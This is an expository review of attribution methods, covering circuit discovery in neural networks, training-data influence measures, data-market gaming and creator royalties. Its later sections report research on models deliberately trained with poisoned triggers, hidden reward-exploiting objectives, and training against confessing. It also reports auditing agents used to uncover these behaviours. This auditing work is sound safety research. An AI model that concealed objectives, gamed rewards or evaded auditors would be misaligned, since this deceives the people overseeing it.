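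They first tested every possible circuit in this network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the neuron's activity. Each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carried out its steps. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. For two candidate algorithms, they changed the result of an intermediate step, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 ways of matching neurons to steps that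 passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm. This is a serious problem for the hope that interventions will settle the question, because these tests are closely related to the ones that separated the candidates in the two-pathway example.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between neurons and algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

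The problem may be milder in models that do many things. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Beyond four there was no significant change. However, they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

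### Different circuits in language models

Researchers can search for a second circuit behind a behaviour, although they can't check every circuit in a language model. Chen and colleagues found a circuit for the name-completion task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each always ranked the right name above the wrong one with all other connections switched off. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

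The two circuits are not simply spare copies of each other, as A and B are. When the researchers removed the first circuit and kept the rest of the model, it chose the right name only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. The second circuit works when everything else is off, but its remaining connections do not make up for the loss of the first circuit. This may be partly because the search method is designed to find circuits whose removal hurts performance.

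Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times. Together, the resulting circuits used 7,382 connections, but only 11 appeared in all of them. For nine common tasks, the researchers found pairs of circuits that overlapped by between 4.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

Yavuz studied alternatives within a small group of neurons. The AI company Goodfire had asked a model a riddle whose answer was Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. To reach that answer, the model first had to identify Simba, the film's main character. Removing 18 selected neurons made it answer "Simba" instead. The experiment shows that the group mattered, but not whether the model needed all 18 neurons or whether others could have had the same effect.

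Yavuz gave three smaller models two-step questions of this kind, selected 12 neurons for each question, and copied in the values those neurons had when the model answered only the first step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying in values for 12 random neurons never did. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

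In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, meaning that it scored the correct answer well above the intermediate one. This may be partly because more subsets are strong enough to overturn a narrow lead than a wide one. Yavuz calls the finding exploratory because the cut-off for confidence was chosen after some of the results had been seen. The search also covered only the 12 selected neurons, so the more confident cases could have alternatives elsewhere.

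### Are they really different mechanisms?

These circuits may be one mechanism described in too much detail. If many connections can carry the same signal, a search that has to keep a few of them might pick different ones each time, making the circuits look more different than they are.

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply. They gave models a copying task in which the model should produce D after seeing A B C D, some other words, and then A B C again. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occurred in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

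At first, the model seemed to have different circuits for rare and common words. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 37%. But two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 38%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search on new samples. The circuits also behaved alike:

- Connections that ACDC selected for only one condition also improved accuracy on the others, by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
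- In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as the full circuits.
- When the researchers replaced the model's internal signals for one band with those for another, the output followed the new signals at least 94% of the time in those four models.

To check whether such tests could detect real differences, the researchers trained small models to either copy from the prompt or use a memorised list, depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference between these two mechanisms.

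The circuits for different word bands did not match perfectly. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and included most of the connections in the others. That is plausible, but it also means the smaller circuits left out something needed for the rarer words.

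Chen and colleagues' results also give the reply some support. The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits were more than 90% accurate by themselves, and the researchers found three connections that reached 86.7%, which looks like a shared core. When they prohibited all three, the search no longer found a good circuit for the whole task, but it did find good circuits without them when the two possible orders of the names were treated as separate tasks. The core might therefore be what the two orders have in common, and each order also has another route.

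The results from small networks are harder to dismiss as differences in detail, because Méloux and colleagues found that the same neurons could fit algorithms with different intermediate steps. This could still be harmless, as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Whether it matters depends on the purpose. One explanation that works may be enough for an engineer who only wants to predict or change the output, but being sure of disabling a behaviour requires knowing about every pathway that can produce it.

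Using coarser components also has a drawback. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole blocks and attention heads were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, a median of 89% of the components in one example's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points with the other search method. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific, since removing them mainly hurt their own task, but their median consistency was only 4%.

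So researchers can make circuits agree by describing them more coarsely, but they may then be describing machinery that the model uses for almost everything. To argue well for one mechanism, they have to show that the circuits are interchangeable and that the same test can tell different mechanisms apart. Bayat Makou and colleagues do both for the copying task. They partly repeated the study with subject–verb agreement and found the same pattern, but results from these two tasks don't show that the reply holds for language models in general.

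### Can certification give a stable answer?

Anani and colleagues accept that individual searches are unstable and look for the parts of a circuit that survive small changes in the examples. Their method works in three steps:

1. Make many smaller versions of the set of examples by deleting each example with probability *p*.
2. Run any circuit-finding algorithm on each version.
3. Keep a component if the algorithm includes it in more than a fraction τ of the runs, and exclude it if the algorithm leaves it out in more than that fraction. Otherwise, make no decision and leave it out of the final circuit.

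With 99.9% confidence, no decision in step 3 would change if someone added, removed or replaced up to *r* examples, where *r* is

log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down.

For image models, the researchers deleted each example with probability *p* = 0.6 and set τ = 0.95. This gives *r* = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one of the 50 photographs that define a category. For GPT-2, they reached *r* = 59 by raising the deletion probability to 99%. With 100 prompts per task, each run of the algorithm then used one prompt on average.

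The certified circuits were also smaller and often more accurate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best average accuracy rose from 83% to 95% while the circuits shrank by about half. On three language tasks, the certified circuits were perfectly accurate with 38% to 75% fewer connections than the ordinary ones. In one example, certification removed neurons that responded to hands and wrists from the circuit for digital watches. These results are useful to anyone who suspects that a circuit depends on quirks of the examples.

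But a stable answer need not be the only answer. Suppose an analyst applies this method to the two-pathway model with an algorithm that always tries to delete A first. Once A is deleted, B is needed, so the algorithm returns B every time. An algorithm that starts with B always returns A. The method would certify both answers, even though they have nothing in common. If the algorithm chose at random which pathway to try deleting first, A and B would each appear in about half of the runs. The method would then leave both undecided and return an empty circuit, which doesn't produce the behaviour.

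Certification thus removes one source of variation, but the analyst still has to make the other choices. Anani and colleagues say that the guarantee holds only for a particular set of examples and a particular kind of change to that set, and warn that people might mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model's behaviour. A rule that always gives the same answer meets the first of Thomas's requirements for an allocation, but someone still has to justify choosing it over other rules.

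### Dividing credit within a circuit

People who agree on the circuit may still disagree on how to divide credit among its parts. In the two-pathway model, interventions show that the circuit consists of both A and B. When X is 1, the two together raise the output from 0 to 1. Whichever component is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, so A's share could be anything from 0 to 1. The Shapley value gives each component half, but none of the interventions in the table favours that split over any other.

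The three connections that Chen and colleagues found are a real example. The researchers removed every combination of them from the full model and measured how often it still preferred the right name.

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Together, the three connections account for 68.8 percentage points of accuracy. If each gets credit for the accuracy the model loses without it, their credits total only 0.4 points. If they are added one at a time and each gets credit for the resulting gain, the second gets more than 68 points, and the first and third get almost nothing. The Shapley value gives each about 23 points. As with the two-input function, further measurements would not determine how to divide the credit.

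In other cases, the split of credit is almost unique even though the circuit is not. The effects of the 12 neurons that Yavuz set to zero in the questions about capitals added up almost exactly, and no two neurons interacted noticeably. Each neuron therefore gets nearly the same share whatever order the neurons join the group in. Yet for 8 of the 10 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce at least half of the group's effect.

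The two-step questions fell in between. The combined effect of a subset of neurons was typically only about 80% of the sum of their separate effects, so part of the credit depended on the order in which the neurons were counted. The group is small enough that a researcher can measure every subset and report how much each neuron's share could vary.

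## Can an output be credited to particular training data?

To see how a training document affects a model, a developer can leave it out and train the model again. Nothing has to take the document's place, whereas researchers who switch off part of a model have to replace it with something. But retraining a large model usually costs too much, and the result varies from one training run to the next. The stakes are also higher for training data than for neurons, because authors and musicians want companies to pay them for the work that models learn from.

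### Rival measures of influence

Let *m* be a number that describes the model's behaviour, such as the probability it gives to a certain answer. The *leave-one-out influence* of a training document is

*m*(model trained on all the data) − *m*(model trained on all the data except that document).

A document's leave-one-out score is its marginal contribution when it is added to the training set last. *Data Shapley*, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2019, is the document's Shapley value. *Data Banzhaf*, which Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia introduced in 2023, is its Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every possible group of the other documents.

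*Influence functions* avoid the cost of retraining. They estimate how the finished model would change if a document counted slightly less during training, and extend that estimate to removing the document altogether:

change in *m* ≈ (1/*N*) ∇*m* · *H*⁻¹∇ℓ.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the model's error on the document, ∇*m* is the gradient of the behaviour, and *H* describes how the total training error curves around the finished model. Simpler gradient methods leave out *H* and estimate how one more small training step on the document would change the behaviour. One of them, TracIn, adds up these effects over training.

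| Measure | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Effect of removing one document and keeping the rest | Retraining for each document |
| Data Shapley | Average effect of adding a document, over all joining orders | Retraining on many subsets |
| Data Banzhaf | Average effect of adding a document to a random group | Retraining on many subsets |
| Influence function | Effect of giving a document slightly less weight | A finished model close to a minimum of its training error |
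| Gradient similarity | Effect of one more training step on a document | A step small enough for a straight-line estimate |

The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that the training error has a single minimum and that training finds it. Neural networks rarely meet these conditions. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result under weaker conditions, including that training lasts long enough and that its steps shrink at a suitable rate. They tracked the effect of a small change in a document's weight throughout training, and showed that it approaches the influence function, except for a component that influence functions ignore. In a test on data about the strength of concrete, the two estimates had a correlation of about 90% late in training. This helps explain why influence functions often work for neural networks,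 although using the effect of a small change in weight to estimate the effect of removing a document entirely is still an approximation.

Methods often rank the same documents differently. Researchers tend to blame approximation error, but Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, found that rankings differed even when each quantity was calculated accurately. They could do this because they used a simple classifier of clothing images whose training error has a single minimum. Removing an example gave a different ranking from increasing its weight, and the ranking for one training step was almost unrelated to the ranking for fully re-optimising the model. Changing the measure of behaviour, for example from the model's error to its raw score for an answer, also changed the ranking.

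Two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong. But if both estimate the same quantity, at least one of them is wrong, and a researcher who can calculate that quantity can find out which.

### Three copies of one document

Suppose a model can learn a certain fact only from one article, and the training data contains three copies of that article. Any one copy is enough for the model to learn the fact. The total credit to divide among the copies is 1 if the model learns the fact and 0 if it does not.

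Leaving out any single copy changes nothing, so each copy gets a leave-one-out score of 0. The Shapley value averages what a copy adds over all the orders in which the three could join. A copy adds 1 if it joins first and 0 otherwise, and it joins first in a third of the orders, so it gets 1/3. The Banzhaf value averages what a copy adds to each of the four possible groups of the other two, including the empty group. A copy adds 1 to the empty group and 0 to the rest, so it gets 1/4.

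Now suppose that one owner holds two of the copies and another owner holds the third.

| Method | Owner of two copies | Owner of one copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, copies as players | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, copies as players | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value, copies as players | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Shapley value, owners as players | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Both Shapley rows follow from the same axioms and the same facts about the model. The owner of two copies gets two thirds of the credit if the players are documents and half if they are owners. Similarly, the three cities' shares of the air fare depended on whether the players were sponsors or lectures. The choice of players is therefore part of the convention.

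Influence functions, which are a gradient method, give identical copies the same score because the copies have the same gradients. Duplicates can still be a problem for such methods. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that redundant documents make attribution in language models less accurate.

If payment depends on the scores, data owners have a reason to create copies. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) describes two sellers with identical data who each receive half of the payment. If one copies the data and sells the copy too, that seller's share rises to two thirds, although the buyer's model is no more accurate.

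Owners can gain by splitting their data as well as by copying it. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) give an example in which two owners' datasets are useful only together, so each gets half. If one owner divides its dataset between two accounts, all three accounts are necessary and each gets a third, so that owner gets two thirds. With ten equally necessary owners, one who uses two accounts would raise its share from 10% to about 18%. Burnat and Davidson conclude that no payment rule can pay every account exactly its Shapley value and also prevent owners from gaining from extra accounts.

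The Banzhaf value can remove the reward for copying, but its scores may not add up to the full total. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that owners gain nothing by copying their data under this method if copies add no value and each dataset adds less to larger groups. In the example with three copies, the owner of two gets 1/2, the same as with one. However, the other owner's score falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and a quarter of the total is left unassigned. If a company scaled the scores up to pay out the full amount, the owners would again get two thirds and one third.

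Burnat and Davidson propose grouping near-identical documents and treating each group as one player. In their tests on artificial data, a provider who used copies and false names received 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times under their method. But someone has to decide how similar two documents must be to count as one. The method also cannot detect an owner who splits a dataset into parts that do not resemble each other, without other evidence that the accounts belong together.

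### The same data, a different model

A neural network's parameters usually start at random values and the training data comes in a random order, so training twice on the same documents produces two different models. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two examples. One of the examples received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

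The influence of an example is therefore a distribution over training runs, and there is more than one way to summarise it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained models on a simple curve-fitting task with and without each data point. Removing one point changed the average prediction the most, but removing another had the largest effect on the distribution as a whole, because it made the predictions vary much more from run to run while changing their average only modestly.

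Panda and colleagues give a case in which even a developer with a clear goal may not know which training example matters more. Removing one harmful example always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% but only in one training run in ten, so the average effect is the same. A developer who will train only once should remove the first example, because removing the second will probably change nothing. But if the developer will train 20 models and keep the best, it is better to remove the second, since there is an 88% chance that at least one model will gain the full 1%.

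One way to get a single ranking of training examples is to measure how easily someone could tell from a model's results whether each example was in its training data. Proponents of this method argue that because training consists of very many small steps, the difference between results with and without an example comes to resemble a shift between two bell curves. The method ranks examples by the size of that shift. This is a reasonable convention for cleaning up data, but it does not settle what the developer of 20 models should do.

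Randomness also affects how researchers interpret failed tests. Earlier studies had found that influence functions predicted leave-one-out retraining poorly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is a valid but noisy test. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of models so little that detecting the effect takes many training runs. In their own tests, common attribution methods approximated that distribution well.

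An author in a dispute may not care about this distribution, because the company released only one model. Averages over retrained models describe what the company's training procedure tends to produce from the data, but the released model may be unusual.

### Checking predictions by retraining

Researchers can test influence scores by changing the training data and training again. The most common test is the *linear datamodeling score*, which *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) sets out as follows:

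1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. For each subset, add up the influence scores of its examples to get a prediction.
3. Train models on each subset and average their actual outputs.
4. Measure how well the predictions rank the subsets by their actual outputs, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

The averages in step 3 always contain some noise, which makes even an accurate method look worse than it is, so the paper also derives a correction.

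These tests take a lot of computation. *STRIDE* (2026) describes one that used 256 subsets for each of four sizes of language model, the largest with 1.38 billion parameters. The validation in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single graphics processor. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a test that takes less computation and measures how much the highest-scoring passages add to the probability of an output. It still defines influence by full retraining.

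Another approach is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. Li and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on science questions, including some poisoned examples that taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. The trigger worked 80.9% of the time. After they removed the 10% of examples that the best method ranked highest and retrained the model, the trigger worked about 5% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

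That method was TracIn, using the model's raw score for the answer as the measure of behaviour. When the researchers used the average error over the whole response instead, TracIn was much worse at finding the poisoned examples. The choice of measure therefore mattered in practice, and the experiment could show which one worked better for this purpose.

For image generators, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, used the fact that a retrained model usually produces nearly the same picture from the same starting noise. For each picture in a generated set, they removed the 2% of training images that their method ranked highest, retrained the model and generated the picture again. They compared the resulting changes with those from removing the same number of images at random. A score of 0.5 means the targeted removals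 had no more effect than random ones, and 1 means perfect separation between the two. Their method scored 0.835, 0.889 and 0.783 on three image collections, averaged over six runs.

These results are good evidence that the scores predict what happens when someone changes the training data, but they do not confirm that the scores are the right shares. Suppose three documents have scores of 1, 2 and 3, which would give them 17%, 33% and 50% of a payment. Adding 10 to each score changes the shares to 31%, 33% and 36%. The scores of the three possible pairs of documents add up to 3, 4 and 5 in the first case and 23, 24 and 25 in the second, so both sets of scores rank the pairs in the same order and get the same linear datamodeling score.

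*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the linear datamodeling score, a test of attributions, may be undefined even when the Shapley values are exact. Suppose a model needs two facts to answer a question, and the training data contains two copies of each. By symmetry, each of the four documents gets 1/4 of the credit. Every pair of documents therefore has a predicted output of 1/2, so the predictions don't rank the pairs. Yet the model can answer after training on one copy of each fact, but not after training on two copies of the same fact. A complete list of the model's outputs for each group of documents would predict these results perfectly, but it still wouldn't determine how to divide the credit.

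The same limit applies to removing many examples at once. The trigger experiment shows that the removed examples mattered as a group, but a lawyer would need a further rule to divide responsibility among the people who supplied them.

Sometimes an auditor only wants to know where the information in an answer can be found. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) treats this question as separate from causal influence. The researchers trained nine language models on 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles, asked about the articles, and tested whether various methods could find a source for each answer. Some documents were decoys that covered the same topic but left out or altered the relevant fact. The best method ranked a correct source in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best standard search method. The test has definite right answers because the researchers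 know which articles state each fact. It does not measure how much a document contributed, and all three copies in the earlier example would count as correct.

### Paying authors by their scores

Some researchers, attribution companies such as Sureel, and music rights organisations such as STIM in Sweden and SOCAN in Canada want AI companies to pay creators according to how much their work influences a model's output. One proposal is the Shapley Royalty Share, which *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) defines as a copyright holder's Shapley value divided by the sum of all holders' values. Because each holder's data counts as one player, a holder can change its share by dividing its data among shell companies. The paper offers a version that reduces this problem, but Burnat and Davidson note that it does not cover holders who also copy or alter their data.

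The amount of computation required is another obstacle. *Content ARCs* (2025), a proposal for managing creators' rights, notes that methods based on the Shapley value do not scale to billions of items. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues report that one accurate method takes two hours to trace a single image to a collection of 100,000, while image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture. They trained a model to imitate such a method, and it takes only a few seconds. Liu and colleagues' fast version takes milliseconds, less time than generating the picture. Computation may therefore stop being the main problem, but a fast imitation keeps the original method's choice of what to measure.

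Creators can seldom check the scores themselves. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what an outsider can do without full access to a company's model. They found that a substitute model gave useful scores if it had the same general architecture as the company's, but not if the outsider had to guess the architecture, even with permission to query the company's model. They also point out that the linear datamodeling score cannot evaluate attributions for one specific trained model, which is what a creator disputing a payment would often need.

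Even when an independent auditor has full access, a company may be able to lower its payments to authors by changing its model after the initial training. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) at Dartmouth College reported this in *FU-AUTHOR*. They trained a small language model on 20 popular books, treating 15 as the work of authors who should be paid and 5 as free to use. An imaginary auditor scored the training passages with one of two gradient-based methods, TRAK or LoGra, and split the payment equally among the highest-scoring passages. The company could not see the scores or alter the auditor's data.

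At first, the authors received 72 cents of every dollar under both methods. Training the model further on their books, which a company might do to make better use of them, reduced their share by 9.1% under TRAK and 6.9% under LoGra. The researchers then combined this training with making the model unlearn some of the free books. Together, the two changes reduced the authors' share by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra. The largest loss for any one author was 88.6% under TRAK and 43.4% under LoGra.

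The changed model still imitated the authors' styles. Another language model matched its text to the right book 82% of the time, up from 67%. But its accuracy at predicting the next character in unseen passages from the authors' books fell from 68% to 48%, a large loss for a company that wants a useful product. Keating and colleagues measured the authors' value to the model by accuracy and style rather than by retraining it without their books, so some of the fall in payments may reflect a real fall in influence.

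The model had only about 11 million parameters, far fewer than commercial language models, and the researchers say they are not arguing that every payment scheme based on attribution would fail. The result is still a serious warning for schemes that use these methods, because a company controls how it trains its model and the scores depend on the resulting model. Before adopting a scheme, the parties could test whether payments fall after ordinary changes to a model that still benefits from the authors' work.

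Some creators might be better off without detailed attribution. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) concludes that a platform paying for music does best to offer royalties when it can measure a catalogue's contribution precisely, and a fixed licence fee when the measurement is noisy. It finds that creators with highly recognisable styles would benefit from royalties, but current methods for audio are too noisy to track their contribution. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) add that blanket licences could meet some financial goals, but a writer who wants to build a reputation needs credit by name. They think the goals of creators, users and companies are too varied and conflicting for any single attribution system, and propose that these groups negotiate the rules for each use.

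Several researchers who develop or compare these methods warn against relying on the scores alone. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* points out that someone acting in bad faith could choose a method that supports their claim, even after other methods had failed to. Liu and colleagues write that scores by themselves "do not establish copying or entitlement to compensation", and call for independent evidence. A low score does not rule out copying either. If the training data contained three copies of an article, a model could reproduce the article word for word even though each copy had a leave-one-out score of zero.

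## Which claims about credit can an experiment refute?

Thomas argued that no observation could verify or refute an allocation. Observations can still refute many other claims that people base on attribution scores. For example, suppose three copies of an article each have a leave-one-out score of zero, and someone concludes that the copies had no effect. Removing all three and retraining the model could refute that conclusion.

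### A test for each claim

| Claim | Observation that would refute it | What to specify first |
|---|---|---|
| The factor has an effect | Adding it to any group of the other factors changes nothing | Baseline and measure of behaviour |
| Removing it changes the outcome | The outcome stays the same without it | The same, plus which other factors remain |
| These parts are enough | The behaviour disappears when only these parts run | What replaces the other parts |
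| Two factors have an interaction of a given size | Four runs give a different size | Scale of measurement |
| One factor outranks another | An admitted allocation reverses the order | Which allocations to admit |
| The factor has a stated share | A recalculation gives a different share | Value function and splitting rule |

One comparison can confirm that a factor has an effect, but showing that it has none may take many. In the two-pathway model, for example, A has an effect only when B is off, so a comparison with B on would miss it. To show that one of 18 form fields has no effect on a decision, a bank would have to add it to each of the 131,072 possible groups of the other 17 fields.

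A claim about removal is easier to refute because it concerns a single comparison. A claim about removing training data must also specify the training procedure. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, defines the effect of removing training tasks relative to a particular training algorithm, not as an intrinsic property of the tasks. Two laboratories that train differently could therefore remove the same data and correctly report different effects.

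To measure the interaction between two factors, a researcher takes the output with both, subtracts the output with each one alone, and adds back the output with neither. For the function *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂, as each input goes from 0 to 1, this gives 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, so a claim that the interaction is 2 is wrong. But the answer depends on the scale. In the earlier purchasing example, 39 of the extra 86 in spending came from interactions between the three changes. If the changes are measured as multiples instead, there is no interaction, because the larger amount always multiplies spending by 1.25, the higher price by 12 and the exchange rate by 1.5, whatever the other two do. A researcher who reports an interaction in a language model likewise has to say whether it concerns the probability of an answer or its logarithm.

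No run of the two-input model could refute the claim that *x*₁ accounts for 1.5 of the 3 units. But anyone can check that its Shapley value is 1.5, with a baseline of zero, by running the model four times and recalculating. This tests whether someone applied the Shapley rule correctly, but not whether the rule was a good choice.

### Rankings that survive every split

A ranking can be a matter of fact even when the shares are not. The three towns' possible charges, in millions of dollars, are 5.3 to 6.5 for A, 2.6 to 4.2 for B and 0.3 to 1.5 for C. These ranges do not overlap, so A pays more than B, and B more than C, under every division within them.

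Evidence can change the ranges themselves. A's lowest charge is the total of 10.6 minus the 5.3 that B and C would pay as a pair. If engineers found that the pair could build its own works for 5.0, A's lowest charge would rise from 5.3 to 5.6.

The towns could also ask who *saves* the most compared with building alone. A and C can each save between 0 and 1.2, and B between 0 and 1.6. One division gives B the whole saving of 1.6. Another charges A 5.3, B 4.2 and C 1.1, so A saves 1.2, B saves nothing and C saves 0.4. Under both divisions, no town or pair of towns pays more than it would under its own best alternative. Whether B saves more than A is therefore a matter of convention, even though the same costs settled who pays more.

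The result also depends on which divisions people admit. If they required only that the charges add up to 10.6, C could pay the whole bill and no ranking would hold under every division. Stricter requirements can settle a ranking that was open. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) defines *semivalues* as rules that weight a player's contributions only by the size of the group it joins. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both semivalues. B adds at least as much saving as A to every group, and it adds 0.4 to C where A adds nothing, so no semivalue can give A a larger saving than B. People can call this ranking a fact if they insist on treating the towns alike, but not if they would accept unequal weights.

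If two factors have a positive interaction, one outranks the other under every split of that interaction when its effect alone exceeds the other's by more than the interaction. With the function 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂, the share of *x*₁ lies between 3 and 4 and the share of *x*₂ between 1 and 2. An equal split gives 3.5 and 1.5. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) also describes a proportional rule, which divides the interaction in proportion to each factor's effect alone and gives 3.75 and 1.25. The shares differ, but *x*₁ ranks first under both rules. If the interaction were 4*x*₁*x*₂, a rule that gave all of it to *x*₂ would reverse the order.

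People may also disagree about the value function. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) proposes a way to measure how well the ranking of training examples holds up when the measure of performance changes. It represents each example as a point in a space and each measure of performance as a direction in that space. Suppose a hospital cares about both missed diagnoses and false alarms but has not decided how to weigh them. If one example scores higher than another on both measures, it ranks higher under every weighting. If each scores higher on one measure, their order depends on the weighting.

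Researchers often test a ranking of an image's pixels by masking the highest-ranked ones in steps and recording how quickly the model's output falls. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) compared such tests on eight datasets. It found that different tests measured different properties of an attribution, and that results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another. It also cites earlier evidence that it matters whether the mask is a block of zeros or random noise. Passing one test is therefore evidence for a ranking under that test's conditions, and a rival ranking may pass a different test.

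### Planting a behaviour and looking for it

Researchers can check whether their tools find the right answer by testing them on a model built to have a known one. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how training rewarded it, and to conceal this when questioned. They asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it, and three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. An AI agent described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found the same objective in only 13% of its attempts, partly because it fixated on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

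One hidden objective is a small sample, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, or giving false solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods.

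An investigating agent questioned each model and finished with ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard. They repeated this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools. Some of the results were:

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
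| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's internal signals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Trying to make models more honest hurt the results because the models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent pursued those instead. Tools that read a model's internal signals helped with some models. For example, one raised the detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8. But none did as well overall as the best tools that only used prompts. Training mattered as much as the tools. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had the more effective training against confession.

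These rates can refute a claim that a tool reliably finds hidden behaviours, but only if the models actually have those behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether 13 AuditBench models showed their planted behaviours. Under criteria fixed in advance, a model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B model did. Only seven passed. If a model hardly shows its planted behaviour, an auditor who finds nothing may be right, but the test still counts the result as a failure. The main AuditBench results come from models based on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which may show their behaviours more reliably.

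Finding a behaviour also differs from finding its cause. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour and its cause in a small language model, which learned to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" because training gave extra reward to some of the responses that contained it. In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without those responses lowered the trigger's success rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect. The rewarded responses were therefore a cause of the behaviour, although ten ordinary training examples had first introduced the association.

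Gradient-based attribution did badly at finding them. It picked out training steps that contained rewarded responses more than four times as often as chance would, but a control that ranked steps by the size of their gradients, without any information about the behaviour, did about as well. Both mostly found the steps in which the model was learning anything at all. When Nautiyal scored individual responses instead, the results changed between training runs, and even between two samples of responses from the same model. One method scored 0.62 on the first sample and 0.53 on the second, where 0.5 is chance.

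### Tracing behaviours that nobody planted

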